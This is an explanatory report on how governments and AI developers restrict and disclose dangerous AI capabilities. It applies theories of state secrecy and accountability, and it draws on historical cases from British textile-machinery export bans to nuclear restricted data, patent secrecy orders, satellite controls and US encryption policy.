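# How governments and developers decide and disclose restrictions on dangerous AI capabilities

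## Who can restrict an AI capability, and what can be disclosed

A restriction on an AI capability limits who may use, download, learn about or build on something that an AI model can do. Developers, the companies and laboratories that build the models, restrict some of their own products, and governments restrict others by law. The public may learn of a restriction from the party that imposed it or from the party subject to it. In 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, announced that it would withhold a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release, so anyone who disagreed knew whom to criticise. In June of that year the US government issued an export order against two Anthropic models, and the public learned of the order because Anthropic was willing to disclose it.

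### What makes a capability dangerous

Most of these restrictions concern cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. A model that programs well can search software for flaws and write code that exploits them. A model that knows laboratory science well can help someone without much training plan work on a pathogen or a toxic chemical. The danger in each case depends on how much the model adds to the help people can already get from textbooks, search engines and colleagues, and on how many people would gain that extra help.

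The same ability serves attackers and defenders because much of their work is the same. A hospital's security team cannot repair a flaw until somebody finds it, and an intruder would search for it in the same way. Vaccine researchers study how a virus escapes the immune system, which a weapon-maker would also want to know. Developers therefore have trouble removing the harmful use of a skill while keeping the useful one, so many restrictions instead limit who can use the model, giving access only to vetted defenders or giving it to them earlier than everyone else.

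Giving defenders a head start helps more in software than in biology. Once a vendor has issued a fix and its customers have installed it, a flaw loses most of its usefulness to an attacker, so a few weeks of secrecy can be enough. A vaccine takes far longer to produce than a software fix and may never come, so secrecy about how to make a pathogen has no natural end date.

### Forms of restriction

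Developers use the term "safeguards" for measures meant to prevent misuse of a released model. These include training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring use and checking user accounts. A jailbreak is any technique that gets a model to provide help its safeguards should block. Other restrictions limit who can access the model in the first place.

| Form | What it does | Who can impose it |
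|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Teaches the model to decline dangerous requests | The developer |
| Filters and monitoring | Screen requests and answers, and flag suspicious use | The developer, or a company that hosts the model |
| Account checks | Reserve some abilities for users who have proved who they are | The developer or the host |
| Staged release | Gives the model to a small approved group first and to the public later | The developer, alone or at a government's request |
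| Withheld weights | Keeps the model's numerical parameters private, so that users reach it only through a service | The developer, or a government through export rules |
| No release | Keeps the model inside the company | The developer, or a government with the legal power to forbid release |
| Licence requirement | Makes a transfer or a foreign user's access depend on official permission | A government |
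| Legal ban | Makes release, export or use unlawful | A legislature, or an agency acting under a statute |

The decision whether to publish a model's weights limits most other decisions about restricting it. If a developer publishes them (known as open weights), anyone can run and alter the model, and the developer cannot take the copies back. Whoever holds a copy can leave out the developer's filters and retrain the model until it stops refusing requests. When a model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can respond to a new jailbreak by changing a filter or closing an account.

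A developer can decline to sell its own product without any statute, but a government needs a legal power to stop the sale. Officials can avoid needing that power by asking the developer not to sell. If the developer agrees, the decision is formally its own, and outsiders may be unable to tell whether the developer or the government really made it.

### Five things that can be disclosed or kept secret

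Suppose that an unreleased model finds a serious flaw in software that hospitals use, and that its developer holds the model back. There are five separate pieces of information here:

- that a restriction exists;
- the rule behind it, for instance a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability that the developer fixed in advance as the trigger for stronger safeguards or limited access;
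- the evidence that the rule applies: what the testers tried, how often the model succeeded, and who checked the results;
- the legal authority, which for a government is a statute or regulation and for a company is usually just its freedom to choose its customers;
- the dangerous detail, meaning the name of the product, the place of the flaw and the code that exploits it.

An attacker who wants to break into a hospital's computer systems needs the details of the software flaw. The AI developer can withhold those details until the vendor has fixed the software and still publish that the restriction exists, the rule and authority behind it, and at least a summary of the evidence. A government that had ordered the restriction could do the same.

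In *Deep Secrecy*, the legal scholar David Pozen (2010) recommended much the same division for the US executive branch. He proposed that Congress could require officials to disclose what types of action they have taken, for what reasons, by what process and under what legal authority, while leaving the specific content secret. His examples of what happens otherwise come from the George W. Bush administration. In August 2002 a Justice Department memo concluded that the federal anti-torture statute did not restrain the President in wartime, and the public saw it only after a leak in the spring of 2004. Keeping this interpretation of a published law secret hid a decision about the limits of presidential power, rather than a detail such as a source's name or a prison's location. *Secret Law* (2018), a law review article, describes such secret rules as a grave threat to accountability, liberty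 and the separation of powers, but grants that they serve practical security purposes and that some are close to harmless.

Evidence is the hardest of the five to separate from the dangerous detail. Attackers can learn where to look from a report that a model defeated one kind of program in an afternoon. Intelligence agencies call the general problem mosaic-making, in which an adversary combines pieces of information that look harmless until they reveal something secret. Pozen accepts that this happens, but objects that the argument could justify withholding almost any fact, and that secrecy also keeps allies and citizens from putting together useful information.

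When evidence is withheld, the public has little basis for judging a claim except trust in the speaker. The political theorist Rahul Sagar, in *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy*, recalls that US Attorney General Alberto Gonzales defended warrantless surveillance as "extremely helpful" against terrorism, then declined to give examples because the programme was classified. A developer that calls its model too dangerous to release but publishes no results leaves its audience in the same position. Outside testers could partly remedy this by reviewing the full results in confidence and publishing their conclusions.

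### Disclosure and accountability

Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) distinguishes accountability from disclosure, though people often treat them as the same thing. It defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the person or body to whom the actor answers. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a parliament, a court, an audit office, a superior or a journalist. The obligation may be formal, informal or self-imposed, as with a voluntary audit. Consequences range from fines to a ruined reputation, and someone other than the forum may impose them. For example, an ombudsman can expose a failing and leave parliament to act.

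Bovens includes the possibility of consequences in his definition of accountability because, without it, an actor is only providing information. Transparency can help a forum hold an actor to account, but it does not create a forum. Under this definition, a developer's announcement that it has restricted a model is disclosure. It becomes part of an accountability relationship if a specific person or body can make the company answer questions about the decision, and if the company can face consequences for a bad answer. Bovens also distinguishes consultation from accountability. A government that asks companies for their views before it writes a rule has received advice, but this does not make it accountable to anyone for the result.

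### Deep and shallow secrets

People cannot question a decision without knowing that it exists. In a 1988 book on private law, the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele distinguished between shallow and deep secrets. An employee who knows that her boss held a meeting about her, but not what was said, faces a shallow secret and can ask for the minutes. The secret is deep if she doesn't know that the meeting took place, because it would never occur to her to ask.

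Pozen adapted the idea to governments, where some officials usually know a secret and others do not. He measures a secret's depth, which is a matter of degree, by how many people know that something is hidden, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how early they learn it. He calls a secret deep when a small group of similar officials hides its existence so well that outsiders cannot learn about, check or influence what the group does, and shallow when ordinary citizens understand that officials are denying them information and can roughly estimate what it is. The variety of people matters as well as the number, so telling a few Justice Department lawyers about a planned covert operation makes the secret shallower, because lawyers are likely to ask whether the operation is legal. Timing also matters, because people who learn of a decision after it has taken effect are too late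 to change it.

How deep a secret looks also depends on how broadly one describes it. Pozen notes that during the Second World War, Americans could expect their government to be developing new weapons, but hardly any could have expected an atomic bomb. Similarly, everyone can read that export controls exist, but that gives little warning that an agency has applied them to one company's AI model.

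In his essay *Democratic Secrecy* (1999), the political scientist Dennis Thompson offered a test for when a democracy may keep secrets. He saw the conflict as internal to democracy, because citizens need publicity to hold officials to account, yet some of the policies they want cannot work in the open. According to *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy*, Thompson defended secrecy not only by the argument from necessity but also where it meets a condition of "second order publicity about first order secrecy". The content may stay hidden if the decision to hide it, and the rules for hiding it, are public. For example, Americans can learn from a published executive order how officials classify documents, but very little about what the documents contain. Immanuel Kant's older publicity test condemns conduct whose guiding principle could not survive being made public. According to the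 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this test may also leave room for actual secrecy, since it applies to the principle and not to the action.

Sagar doubts that such a test can restrain anyone. In the version he examines, by Thompson and Amy Gutmann, a government that wanted secret prisons would need public approval for the policy but could keep any particular prison secret. Giving reasons for a secret can damage it, and the executive, whose conduct the test was supposed to check, must judge how much. Sagar reports that US officials refused for decades to publish even general information about the intelligence budget on the grounds that disclosure would do such damage. Thompson himself conceded that some policies would fail if officials admitted to them even in general terms. A secret that passes the test may also still hide wrongdoing. Jenny-Brooke Condon, a law professor, writes of shallow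 secrets that conceal illegal or potentially illegal government conduct.

These objections weaken the test most when officials apply it case by case. They are weaker against a demand that a government or developer publish its rule before it knows which models the rule will apply to, because a general standard reveals nothing about a flaw that nobody has found yet.

### Deciding in private and deciding in public

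One argument for making decisions privately is speed. A developer may want to close access to a dangerous ability the day after finding it, and a public consultation would take months. Announcing a restriction before it takes effect could also alert attackers, who could use the model or copy its weights in the meantime. Early disclosure can also cause harm while the facts are still uncertain. Pozen imagines health officials who detect an unknown virus and stay quiet until they know how it spreads, to avoid a panic that may prove groundless.

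The remaining argument for secrecy is that it protects candour, and governments use it often. Universiteit Leiden's *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (2026) recounts that the British government refused to disclose the minutes of Cabinet discussions about military action in Iraq, claiming that effective Cabinet government required secrecy. People may keep their doubts to themselves if they expect to read their own words in a newspaper. But candour justifies less secrecy than those who invoke it tend to claim, because a government can protect what people said in a meeting without hiding that they met or what they decided. Pozen points out that everyone knows the justices of the US Supreme Court discuss cases in closed conferences, and the justices still seem able to deliberate.

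The most practical argument for making decisions publicly is that outsiders can correct errors. A small group that works in secret hears fewer objections and misses facts that outsiders know. These outsiders include rival developers, academic researchers and the people who maintain the affected software, and some of them may know that a supposedly new ability is already available elsewhere. Publicity also protects equal treatment, because a company that can read the rule can check whether officials have applied it to its competitors. Private orders make it easier for officials to favour a friendly firm or punish a critical one.

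The consent argument for openness does not depend on openness producing better results. According to the Blog of the APA (2026), closed decisions threaten the idea that citizens are "co-authors" of the policies they are subject to. Consent can also support secrecy. *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* argues that the legislation giving people a right to government information also defines what the government may withhold, so both have the same democratic basis. In Pozen's account, citizens authorise a kind of secrecy, officials later use it, and citizens then judge the results. This process breaks down if a secret is so deep that citizens never get to that last step.

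On balance, the arguments for secrecy are strong for dangerous technical details and for the hours or weeks before a restriction takes effect, but much weaker for the rule itself and its legal authority. Keeping the existence of a policy secret needs more justification. Pozen suggests this is least objectionable when officials have clear authority, face a crisis, pursue a narrow and uncontroversial aim, would cause severe harm by disclosing the policy, and afterwards admit what they did as fully and quickly as they can.

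### Four questions for any restriction

1. Who decided? The name on an announcement may not settle this, since a company can act at an official's request.
2. By what rule? A threshold that existed before the tests constrains the decision-maker more than a reason that appears afterwards.
3. What did the decision-maker disclose, and what did the public learn only from others? Each of the five kinds of information needs its own answer, with a date.
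4. Who could challenge the decision? The challenger might be the developer, a customer, a competitor, a legislature or a court, and each needs both the standing to object and enough information to do so. Courts and freedom-of-information laws act only when somebody brings a case or files a request, so they offer little help to a person who does not know that a restriction exists.

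## Strategic industries kept closed: textile machinery, atomic energy and satellites

Governments kept technologies from foreigners, and sometimes from their own citizens, long before AI models existed. Britain tried for more than a century to stop skilled workers, and later textile machines, from leaving the country. The United States has controlled knowledge about nuclear weapons since 1946, and for most of the time since 1976 it has treated commercial satellites as arms. A technology policy can be closed because it keeps the technology from outsiders, or because officials make decisions about it out of public view. In these three industries, the laws were public, and most of the secrecy was in how officials applied them.

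### British artisans and textile machines

In the early eighteenth century, much industrial knowledge existed only in the heads of skilled workers. According to a history published by Grove Atlantic, there were few reliable textbooks or journals, so the best way to steal an innovation was to bribe a workman to leave his employer. Parliament therefore restricted workers first. In 1719 it forbade craftsmen to emigrate to France or any other rival country and set a penalty for enticing them, mainly because it feared losing iron founders and watchmakers.

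The French government recruited workmen anyway. The heritage network ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer* describes John Holker, a Jacobite born near Manchester, who spent several decades collecting tools and samples and recruiting experienced workmen for France. Parliament responded by banning the export of machines as well. David Jeremy's *Damming the Flood* (1977) lists Acts of 1774, 1781 and 1782 on textile equipment, then Acts of 1785 and 1786 on the metal trades. The 1786 Act also covered equipment for making paper, glass, pottery and leather goods. That same year, Parliament narrowed the bans by dropping the clauses on cheap wood cards, which workers used to comb fibres.

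Parliament therefore made the rule in printed statutes that any exporter could read. The Board of Trade, the government's commerce committee, coordinated enforcement, and customs officers searched for people and crates at the ports. Emigrants had to get past these officers, if necessary by lying under oath. In a letter of January 1817 that Jeremy quotes, a cutler named Samuel Mearbeck told his mother that officials in Boston had asked whether he swore falsely to get his tools out of England, and that he answered with a joke. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blog summary of Jeremy's article, reports that smugglers also loaded heavy machinery at major ports and could buy insurance against discovery.

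In 1824, after a select committee had published six reports on artisans and machinery, Parliament repealed the emigration laws. It kept the machinery bans, but the Board of Trade could license exceptions. A mechanic could now lawfully move abroad and build a machine there that his former employer needed permission to ship. Officials decided applications case by case, so an exporter could not tell from the statute whether he could ship a given machine. Jeremy used the applications in the Board's "Machinery Books", which run from 1825 to 1843, to compile the machines' destinations, the fibre they processed and the stage of production they served.

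The people with the most to lose from the bans could argue against them in public. Grace's Guide's *Expatriate British Engineers in the Industrial Revolution* notes that many industrialists opposed the bans, partly because the bans shrank their market and partly because they gave other countries a reason to develop their own machines. Parliament took evidence again in 1825 and 1841, and repealed the remaining bans in 1843.

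The bans probably made copying the technology slower and more expensive, but nobody has measured by how much. Jeremy worked from the records of the Board, the Privy Council and the customs service, and concluded that the policy became more contradictory and harder to enforce over time, despite great ingenuity among the officials. Harris's *Industrial Espionage and Technology Transfer* likewise finds that France went on acquiring British workers, machinery and methods after the 1719 Act. Both are good evidence that people evaded the bans, but neither establishes when the machines would have reached France or America without them. Jeremy's earlier study of the Philadelphia region, *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States*, attributed the timing of the transfer to market forces, technical constraints and deliberate efforts to help or hinder it, so the bans may have caused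 some delay.

### Restricted data

American nuclear law went further than the British statutes on textile machinery by controlling the information itself. Quist's *Security Classification of Information* describes all atomic-energy information in the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, as "born classified", meaning that officials treated it as secret from the moment it was produced. They gave little thought to the principles of classification until they considered releasing some of the information around the end of the war.

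Congress gave this practice a legal basis in 1946. The Atomic Energy Act moved control from the Army to a five-member civilian commission, and *Security Classification of Information* identifies it as the first US statute to establish a programme to restrict the spread of information. Congress named the protected category "restricted data". In the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, Congress listed among its purposes controlling information while still letting it circulate to encourage scientific progress.

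Ordinary classification requires an official to decide that a document is secret, but restricted data is classified automatically. The category covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified the data. A physicist who works out a weapon design at home from library books has therefore produced restricted data. In *‘Born Classified’*, the lawyer James Goodale (1979) pointed out that under this theory the government does not have to show that anyone classified or leaked the information.

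In 1954 Congress let private companies own and run nuclear reactors under licence, which they could hardly do without some of this knowledge. The new Act, as reproduced by Casemine, said that the dissemination of scientific and technical information "should be permitted and encouraged". It kept the restricted data category, which now applied to private industry as well as government laboratories.

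### The Progressive case

The main court test of the born-secret rule came in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist without access to classified files, had written an article on how a hydrogen bomb works for *The Progressive*, a magazine in Madison, Wisconsin. On 27 February the managing editor sent a copy to the Department of Energy and asked it to check the technical accuracy. Two department officials, one of them the director of classification, concluded that a significant portion was restricted data. The department offered to help rewrite those passages so that the rest could appear. On 7 March the magazine told the department that it would publish the article unchanged, and the government sued the next day.

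In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), Judge Robert Warren blocked publication of an article about the hydrogen bomb, with a temporary order on 9 March and a preliminary injunction on 26 March. He believed it was the first time an American court had restrained a publication this way. He worried that the article could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and build the bomb sooner, though he did not think it was a do-it-yourself guide, since building one takes a large industry and many scientists. Only five countries had the weapon at the time, some twenty-six years after the first American test.

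The defendants said that the material was already public and that citizens needed it to judge nuclear policy. Warren found concepts in the article that he could not find in the open literature, and he saw no reason why the public needed technical details of bomb construction for an informed debate. He also reasoned that a wrongful injunction would seriously infringe the freedom of the press but a later court could correct it, whereas a wrongful refusal might contribute to nuclear war, which would be irreversible.

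That reasoning favours secrecy whenever the government can describe a large enough catastrophe, however small the article's contribution to it. Warren also had a narrower basis for his decision, because Congress had passed a specific statute on this kind of data. The government had no such statute in 1971, when it failed to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of decision-making on Vietnam. But Warren added that he would have granted the injunction even without a statute.

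Before ruling, the judge offered the parties a compromise suggested by the Federation of American Scientists, a group concerned with security policy. A panel of two weapons scientists, two media representatives and a lawyer as chair, all with security clearance, would try to agree on which passages to delete. He warned that he would issue the injunction if either side refused, and he issued it that afternoon.

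The magazine asked Warren to reconsider in June, after its side learned that two government reports on thermonuclear weapons had been on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library for several years. Officials had declassified them by mistake. The government conceded that one of the reports revealed all three concepts it was trying to protect. It argued in a closed hearing that the information was still secret despite the mistake, and Warren agreed in his second ruling in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*. He could not tell whether foreign scientists had read the reports, and held that the error had not legally put them in the public domain. He dismissed recent newspaper and magazine articles on the subject as speculation.

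Warren explained why speculation mattered less by quoting an earlier ruling that readers discount a reporter's guess but believe an official in a position to know. The same reasoning counted against the government, because by suing it had confirmed to every reader of the court file that Morland had got something important right. The defendants argued that this had made articles written in the context of the case authoritative.

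In September 1979, after another Madison newspaper printed a letter containing similar information, the government gave up trying to block the article. The Harvard Crimson's *At Last* welcomed the end of the six-month effort and reported that the article would appear in the magazine's next issue. No higher court ruled on whether information can be born secret in private hands. The government has continued, though rarely, to classify privately generated nuclear information, most recently in 2001 according to the Federation of American Scientists.

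The magazine could fight because it knew about the restriction, the statute and the officials' objections, and because a judge could rule on all of them. On Pozen's scale, this was a shallow secret. It is harder to say what the secrecy achieved. Secrecy could explain why few countries had hydrogen bombs in 1979, but Warren's own observation that few had the industry to build one could explain it equally well.

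### Secrecy orders on private inventions

Anyone who applies for an American patent passes through a security screen, though most private inventors never deal with nuclear data. ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2019), citing research by the economist Daniel Gross, reports that the patent office issued more than 11,000 secrecy orders during the Second World War. Officials lifted most of them in 1945. By 1951 nearly 2,400 orders were in force again, according to *Invention Secrecy Act*, an encyclopedia entry, and Congress made the system permanent that year.

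The US Patent and Trademark Office set out the current procedure in a public notice, USPTO (2025), and the patent lawyer Steve Hansen (2026), in *Your patent sucks*, has described how it looks to an inventor:

1. An inventor files an application. American inventors must normally file at home first or obtain a licence to file abroad, and can lose their US patent rights if they do neither.
2. Patent office staff screen the application and refer anything that may affect national security to the armed services or another agency.
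3. If the head of that agency considers that publication would harm national security, the Commissioner for Patents must issue a secrecy order.
4. The office then withholds both publication and the patent. Examiners carry on until the application is ready for approval, and stop there.
5. An inventor who publishes the invention anyway faces a fine of $10,000 and two years in prison.
6. The order lasts for one year. The agency can renew it every year without limit, and the office notifies the inventor each time.
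7. The inventor can petition for permission to disclose the invention to particular people, or for a change or an end to the order. The patent office forwards the petition to the defence agency, which decides.
8. The inventor can claim compensation in the Court of Federal Claims, but must prove a loss on a product that may never have reached the market.

The Commissioner can issue three kinds of order. The mildest allows foreign filing in certain countries and is meant only to prevent unlawful exports. The second is stricter and applies the ordinary rules for classified material. The third, a general order, covers cases that fit neither of the others.

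Orders are hard to challenge because, under step 7, the agency that asked for an order also decides whether to lift it. Hansen says an inventor cannot go to court to have an order lifted. The patent office expects about five petitions a year to rescind an order and twenty to modify one or permit disclosure, which is very few for a system of this size.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, a table of patent office figures, shows that the number of secrecy orders in force rose from 5,915 at the end of the 2020 fiscal year to 6,471 at the end of 2024. New orders rose from 45 in 2020 to 356 in 2024, when the Navy sponsored 168 of them. Hansen gives the latest total as 6,543, which matches the 2024 total plus the 102 new orders and minus the 30 rescissions that the web page *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* reports for 2025. IPWatchdog's *Patent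 Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025) puts the usual number of new orders at about 50 out of 600,000 applications a year. That is far too low for 2024, although 356 orders would still be only about one for every 1,700 applications.

Many of these orders fall on government contractors, who expect secrecy. "John Doe" orders, which fall on private inventors, are more troubling. The Federation of American Scientists (2018) calls them constitutionally suspect because they restrain a private citizen's speech in advance. The patent office imposed 43 John Doe orders in 2018, 25 in 2023, none in 2024 and, according to Hansen, 18 in 2025.

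The secrecy order scheme is a shallow secret, since anyone can read the statute and the yearly totals. Only the inventor and a few officials know about a particular order, which makes it a deep secret, much like an is-informed letter, the non-public notice by which the Commerce Department tells one company that it needs an export licence. Outside oversight therefore falls to bodies that can examine the scheme as a whole, as the House Committee on Government Operations did in a 1980 report that also covered restricted data and cryptography outside government.

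Officials may also have good reason to hide part of the rule. Mondaq's *The Patent You Can Never Publish* reports that Britain, which runs a similar scheme, outlines the kinds of technology it screens for but keeps the keywords and performance figures secret. An applicant who knew the figures could word an application to avoid them. But the secrecy also prevents honest applicants from knowing in advance whether their applications will be flagged.

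There is some evidence that secrecy hinders later inventors. ITIF, citing Gross's study, reports that secret patents filed in 1945 received 15 per cent more citations than those filed in 1940. Officials lifted most secrecy orders in 1945, so the later filings generally spent less time hidden. The gap is what one would expect if secrecy kept people from building on an idea, though inventions of 1940 and 1945 may have differed in other ways.

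### CoCom

One country's export ban does little if its allies sell the same goods. In 1949 the United States and its Western European allies set up CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, to agree on what they would keep from the Soviet bloc. Japan joined soon afterwards. The committee met in Paris, had no founding treaty and decided by consensus. It maintained lists of munitions, nuclear items and civilian goods with military uses, which each member applied under its own law.

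CoCom restricted access to its deliberations as well as to technology. An exporter could read the controls that its own government published, but not the discussions in which diplomats had settled them. If one government had insisted on controlling an item for commercial rather than military reasons, companies elsewhere had no good way to find out. CoCom also answered to no court or parliament. An exporter could only complain to its own government, which could say with some truth that it had promised its allies to enforce the controls.

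The talks were kept private so that allies could make concessions without admitting them at home. The controls did not stop every sale. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway supplied the Soviet Union with restricted machine-tool equipment that could be used to make quieter submarine propellers. CoCom closed in 1994, after the Soviet bloc had collapsed.

### Satellites on the munitions list

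The United States continued to control satellites on its own. It restricts exports of sensitive goods through two lists. The State Department runs the munitions list under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), and the Commerce Department runs a more flexible list for dual-use goods, which are civilian products that also have military uses. Commercial satellites have moved between the two. According to John Hoffner's *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”* (2020), they spent 34 of the 44 years between 1976 and 2020 on the munitions list.

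Commercial satellites first came off the US Munitions List in 1996. Shortly afterwards, a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite failed, and an insurance broker demanded an explanation before it would cover further launches. Engineers from the American manufacturers Loral and Hughes joined the review with no US official present. The government later alleged that the companies had helped China work out what was wrong with its rockets, which could also help it improve its missiles. Loral alone paid a $14 million fine, according to the law firm Milbank's *ITAR Reform*.

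Their licences had covered the satellites but not data about the launch vehicle, so the problem was what the engineers discussed, not which list the satellites were on. Several members of Congress nevertheless blamed the looser controls. A 1998 defence act put satellites and all other space-related items on the munitions list from 1999 and took away the president's power to remove them. The decision was fully public, and reversing it required another act of Congress.

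US export controls also applied to any foreign satellite with an American component, however small, according to the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs. Buyers therefore began to look for satellites without American parts. In 2002 the French company Alcatel Space started to market its products as "ITAR-free".

Estimates of the damage vary widely. A 2007 study led by the Air Force Research Laboratory found that US companies' share of the world satellite manufacturing market fell from 63 per cent in 1996–1998 to 41 per cent in 2002–2005. Companies in the study reported losing $2.35 billion in foreign sales over 2003–2006 because of licensing problems. New Space Economy, a trade website, cites a fall in market share from 83 per cent to about 50 per cent by 2008, and an academic estimate of up to $6 billion in lost business between 1999 and the mid-2000s. A Commerce Department survey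 put the loss for 2009–2012 at $988 million to $2 billion.

Hoffner, writing for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that export control explains much less of the fall than these reports claimed. The US share had almost recovered by 2009 and reached 69 per cent in 2013, while the controls were still in force. The fall also coincided with the telecommunications crash of the early 2000s, in which the satellite operators Iridium and Globalstar went bankrupt. And the statistics count a satellite's revenue in the year of its launch, often three years or more after the sale, so the high share of 1996 to 1998 came largely from satellites ordered in the early 1990s, when ITAR applied to them too.

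This delay is a particular problem for the claim that ITAR-free satellites took the market. The first of them to earn any revenue flew in April 2005, so they can explain almost none of the decline between 2002 and 2005. US investigators later found that the most profitable model in the French line contained American parts for which the suppliers had never obtained licences, and by 2013 the manufacturer had scrapped the line.

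Hoffner's argument does not rule out losses from licensing. Customers may have avoided American suppliers without buying anything labelled ITAR-free, and he accepts that the US share might have been even higher under looser rules. The surveys are direct evidence of lost sales, though they come from companies that wanted the rules changed. On balance, licensing cost American firms some business, but nobody can say with confidence that it caused most of the fall in market share.

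Congress gave the president back the power to move satellites off the munitions list in late 2012, as Freethink's *Why the U.S. government treated satellites and machine guns as the same* recounts. The State Department published its new rule, *Amendment to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations*, in May 2014, saying it wanted to describe more precisely which spacecraft needed munitions controls. The change took effect on 10 November 2014, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *Export Controls*. The law firm Wiley's *U.S. State and Commerce Departments Reform Export Controls Applicable to Satellites* lists most commercial communications satellites, planetary rovers and radiation-hardened chips among the items that moved to the Commerce list. The reform did not reopen China, which had been the main market for ITAR-free satellites, because Congress kept the embargo on China as a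 condition of the reform.

### Was closed policy the norm?

In these histories, it is partly true that governments normally keep the technology of strategic industries closed, so restrictions on AI technology would not be entirely unusual. It is much less true that governments keep the rules for that technology closed.

| Control | In force | What the public could read | What stayed inside government |
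|---|---|---|---|
| British ban on artisans leaving | 1719 to 1824 | The statutes | Handling of individual cases |
| British ban on exporting textile machinery | 1774 to 1843 | The statutes and the parliamentary inquiries | The Board of Trade's reasoning on licences |
| Restricted data | Since 1946 | The legal definition and the penalties | The data |
| Patent secrecy orders | Since 1951 in peacetime | The statute and yearly totals | Which inventions, and why |
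| CoCom | 1949 to 1994 | National control lists | The negotiations behind the lists |
| Satellites as munitions | 1999 to 2014 | The statute and the list | Individual licence decisions |

CoCom is the only case in the table where governments agreed on the rule in private. In the other cases, a legislature debated the restriction publicly and left officials to apply it quietly. CoCom is therefore the table's only precedent for an unpublished rule, and it consisted of commitments between governments rather than orders from a government to its own companies.

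Three industries that governments closed also can't show what governments normally do, because the sample leaves out the industries they left alone. The patent figures give a better idea of how often governments impose restrictions, at least for inventions. Even in 2024, when there were unusually many secrecy orders, the United States let more than 99.9 per cent of patent applications proceed without one.

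The controls on civilian goods all ended or loosened, though the British ones lasted between 69 and 105 years. Controls have lasted on weapons information, which countries have little commercial reason to release. The pressure to lift the civilian controls came from exporters who could name the sales they were losing. An inventor under a secrecy order has a harder time pressing for change, because explaining the losses it caused may mean describing the invention.

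## Encryption in the United States, 1975 to 2000: limits negotiated in private, then argued in public

For decades the United States listed encryption products as munitions, alongside satellites and tanks. Exporters could read the list, but not the detailed criteria officials used to decide which encryption products could be exported. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, set most of the limits in private dealings with a single company, a group of academics or a trade association. The argument became public in 1993, and by January 2000 the government had dropped most of the controls.

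### Keys and key length

Encryption scrambles a message using a mathematical procedure, called an algorithm, and a string of ones and zeros, called a key. Someone who knows the algorithm but not the key can try a brute-force attack, testing every possible key until readable text appears.

Each binary digit, or bit, can be 0 or 1. A one-bit key therefore has two possible values, a two-bit key has four and a three-bit key has eight. Each added bit doubles the search, because every shorter key can now end in either a 0 or a 1. A key of n bits has 2^n possible values:

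- 2^40 = 1,099,511,627,776, or about 1.1 trillion keys
- 2^56 = about 72,000 trillion keys
- 2^56 ÷ 2^40 = 2^16 = 65,536

A computer that takes an hour to try every 40-bit key would take about seven and a half years to try every 56-bit key. On average, an attacker finds the right key halfway through the search.

This arithmetic applies when sender and receiver share one secret key. Public-key encryption, which lets strangers set up a shared key over an open line, uses much longer keys. An attacker breaks RSA, the best-known public-key system, by splitting a large number into its two prime factors, which takes far less work than trying every number of that length. A 512-bit RSA key is therefore much weaker than a shared secret key of the same length.

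### The Data Encryption Standard

In 1973 and again in 1974, the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency later renamed NIST, publicly asked for algorithms to protect the government's unclassified data. It chose an IBM algorithm, which became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977. IBM's original version used a 128-bit key, while the standard used 56 bits, according to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996). IBM shortened the key on the NSA's advice and, at the NSA's request, did not publish all of its design criteria, according to *Communications Privacy* (1993), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO.

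Some cryptographers suspected that the NSA wanted a key short enough to find by trying every possibility, or had hidden a trapdoor, a secret way to read messages without the key. The Bureau held two workshops on the algorithm. At the first, in August 1976, its officials said their existing machines would need 17,000 years for a brute-force attack. Most participants thought a purpose-built machine costing $10 million to $12 million could do it in six months to ten years. One scientist argued that by 1990 a $72 million machine could do it in a day.

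In April 1978, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence published an *Unclassified Summary* of its classified study of the NSA's role in developing the Data Encryption Standard (DES). The summary concluded that the NSA had convinced IBM that a shorter key was sufficient and had indirectly helped to develop one part of the algorithm, but had not tampered with the design. It also concluded that IBM had made all the pertinent decisions. Most of the scientists the committee consulted considered DES more than adequate for at least five to ten years.

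The committee's findings address the suspected trapdoor better than the short key. The NSA did not need to tamper with the design if it could persuade IBM to accept 56 bits, and the summary does not explain how it persuaded IBM. The scientists' forecast held up, since nobody publicly broke a DES key until 1997. According to the National Research Council, some of the NSA's changes seem to have strengthened DES against differential cryptanalysis, a method of attack not widely known at the time, but the secrecy hid this too. Publishing the design criteria might have calmed the critics, but it could also have taught others the attack.

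The Senate committee was a forum in Bovens's sense, but it questioned the NSA about the agency's private advice to IBM only after DES had become the standard.

### Voluntary review of research papers

Academic cryptography worried the NSA as well. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers warning that papers at an upcoming symposium might violate the arms export rules. The Senate committee found that he had acted on his own initiative. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) recounts that the symposium went ahead, but faculty advisers presented some graduate students' papers so that the universities would provide legal backing. The patent office then imposed secrecy orders on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin, and on a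 cheap voice scrambler that three Seattle engineers planned to sell. It lifted both orders in 1978 after public protests.

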